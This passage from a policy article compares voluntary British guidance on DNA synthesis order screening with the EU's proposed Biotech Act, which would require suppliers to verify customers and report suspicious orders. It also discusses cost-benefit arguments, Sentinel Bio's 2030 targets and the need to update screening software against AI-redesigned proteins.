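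The guidance gives suppliers a common standard, but they can ignore it without breaking the law. It also leaves the government with limited information about whether companies follow it. RAND Europe and DSIT, the former science department, have surveyed the industry on how it implements responsible practices, with a focus on screening. The answers may be useful, but companies with poor screening have little reason to describe it candidly.

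Pressure for a law has grown. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in December 2025. When a member of the House of Lords asked about it, the minister Lord Vallance said that DSIT and its advisory panel had invited the think tank to present the analysis, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

*UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (Internet Info Agency, August 2026) reported that the government was considering new legislation on biological weapons and might amend existing laws to create a screening system, under which laboratories would have to verify their customers and report suspicious activity. Singapore's Berita Harian carried a similar story the same day, *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). Both accounts are secondhand, and the government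 does not appear to have publicly confirmed the plan. Britain may therefore regulate DNA synthesis before it regulates frontier AI, but it has not committed to doing so.

#### The European proposal

For each sale of a listed product, the proposed Biotech Act would require the supplier to verify the customer's identity, record the order and judge whether the customer had a legitimate need. The customer would have to name an institution or company, document that it was legitimate and explain the intended use. The supplier could skip most of these checks if it had made equivalent ones within the previous five years and the new order was not significantly different.

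The supplier would have to refuse a suspicious order and report it within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to law enforcement. Warning signs would include a customer whose identity the supplier can't verify or whose intended use doesn't match their job. Benchtop machines would need built-in screening, because their users don't send each sequence to an outside supplier.

National inspectors could visit companies and make test purchases. These checks would resemble AISI's attacks on model safeguards, except that a company that failed could face a penalty. Member states could impose fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The percentage is higher than the AI Act's 3%, but there is no €15 million alternative, so a DNA supplier with a turnover of €40 million would face a fine of at most €2 million.

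The legitimate-need requirement also covers products that EU suppliers provide to people outside the EU, although the detailed checks are written for sales on the EU market. A British laboratory buying from a German supplier might therefore have to meet an EU standard that no British law imposes.

"Biotech Act" refers to two texts, which makes the proposal's progress easy to misunderstand. The biosecurity rules are in a regulation, while a separate directive covers genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. In June, EU ministers agreed a position on the directive, not the regulation, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026). The European Parliament's November vote on modified microbes did not adopt the DNA rules either. Negotiations after that vote were due to begin on 7 December, according to *GM microbes* (2026),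 a report by the campaign group Save Our Seeds.

#### What would compulsory checks add?

Sentinel Bio, the charity that helped fund the Active Site trial, has set goals for 2030 that make the difference easier to see. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough illustration, if 80% of suppliers screened and each of them caught a dangerous order nine times out of ten, a supplier chosen at random would stop it with a probability of

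0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

A buyer who approached three suppliers at random would then meet at least one refusal about 98% of the time (1 − 0.28³). The police might never hear of it under voluntary guidance, whereas the European proposal should lead to a report within a day of the first refusal. Much of the benefit of a law would therefore come from the duty to report, even if screening became no more accurate.

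The calculation assumes that buyers can't tell which suppliers are careless, so Sentinel Bio also wants enough uncertainty about suppliers' practices to stop a bad actor from finding the careless ones. A law would help by reducing the number of careless suppliers.

Supporters of compulsory checks point out that similar rules already exist for explosives. Eloise Todd of the Pandemic Action Network said that if a suspicious person ordered fertiliser that could be used in a bomb, "flags would go off somewhere", according to Science|Business' *EU urged to consider DNA order screening to prevent an engineered pandemic*. The main objection is the burden on researchers, almost all of whom have nothing to do with weapons. Sentinel Bio accepts that access must stay cheap and easy for legitimate researchers, and the proposed five-year exemption for known customers should help.

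RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance and a compulsory EU law with an intermediate option, in which the EU would attach screening conditions to research funding and public procurement. Britain could do something similar without regulating every supplier. These conditions would influence universities and other publicly funded laboratories, but the buyers who cause most concern are unlikely to depend on government grants.

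American rules may matter as much as European or British ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that if the United States required screening for access to its market, suppliers elsewhere might adopt it for commercial reasons. This could raise standards in Britain without a British law, at least among suppliers that want American customers.

Screening also has to keep up with design tools. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that updates substantially improved detection. The software has to be tested repeatedly against new designs, and AISI's biological expertise could help with this. DNA screening offers almost no protection against chemical weapons. Nerve agents contain no DNA, so governments have to rely on separate controls on chemicals and equipment.
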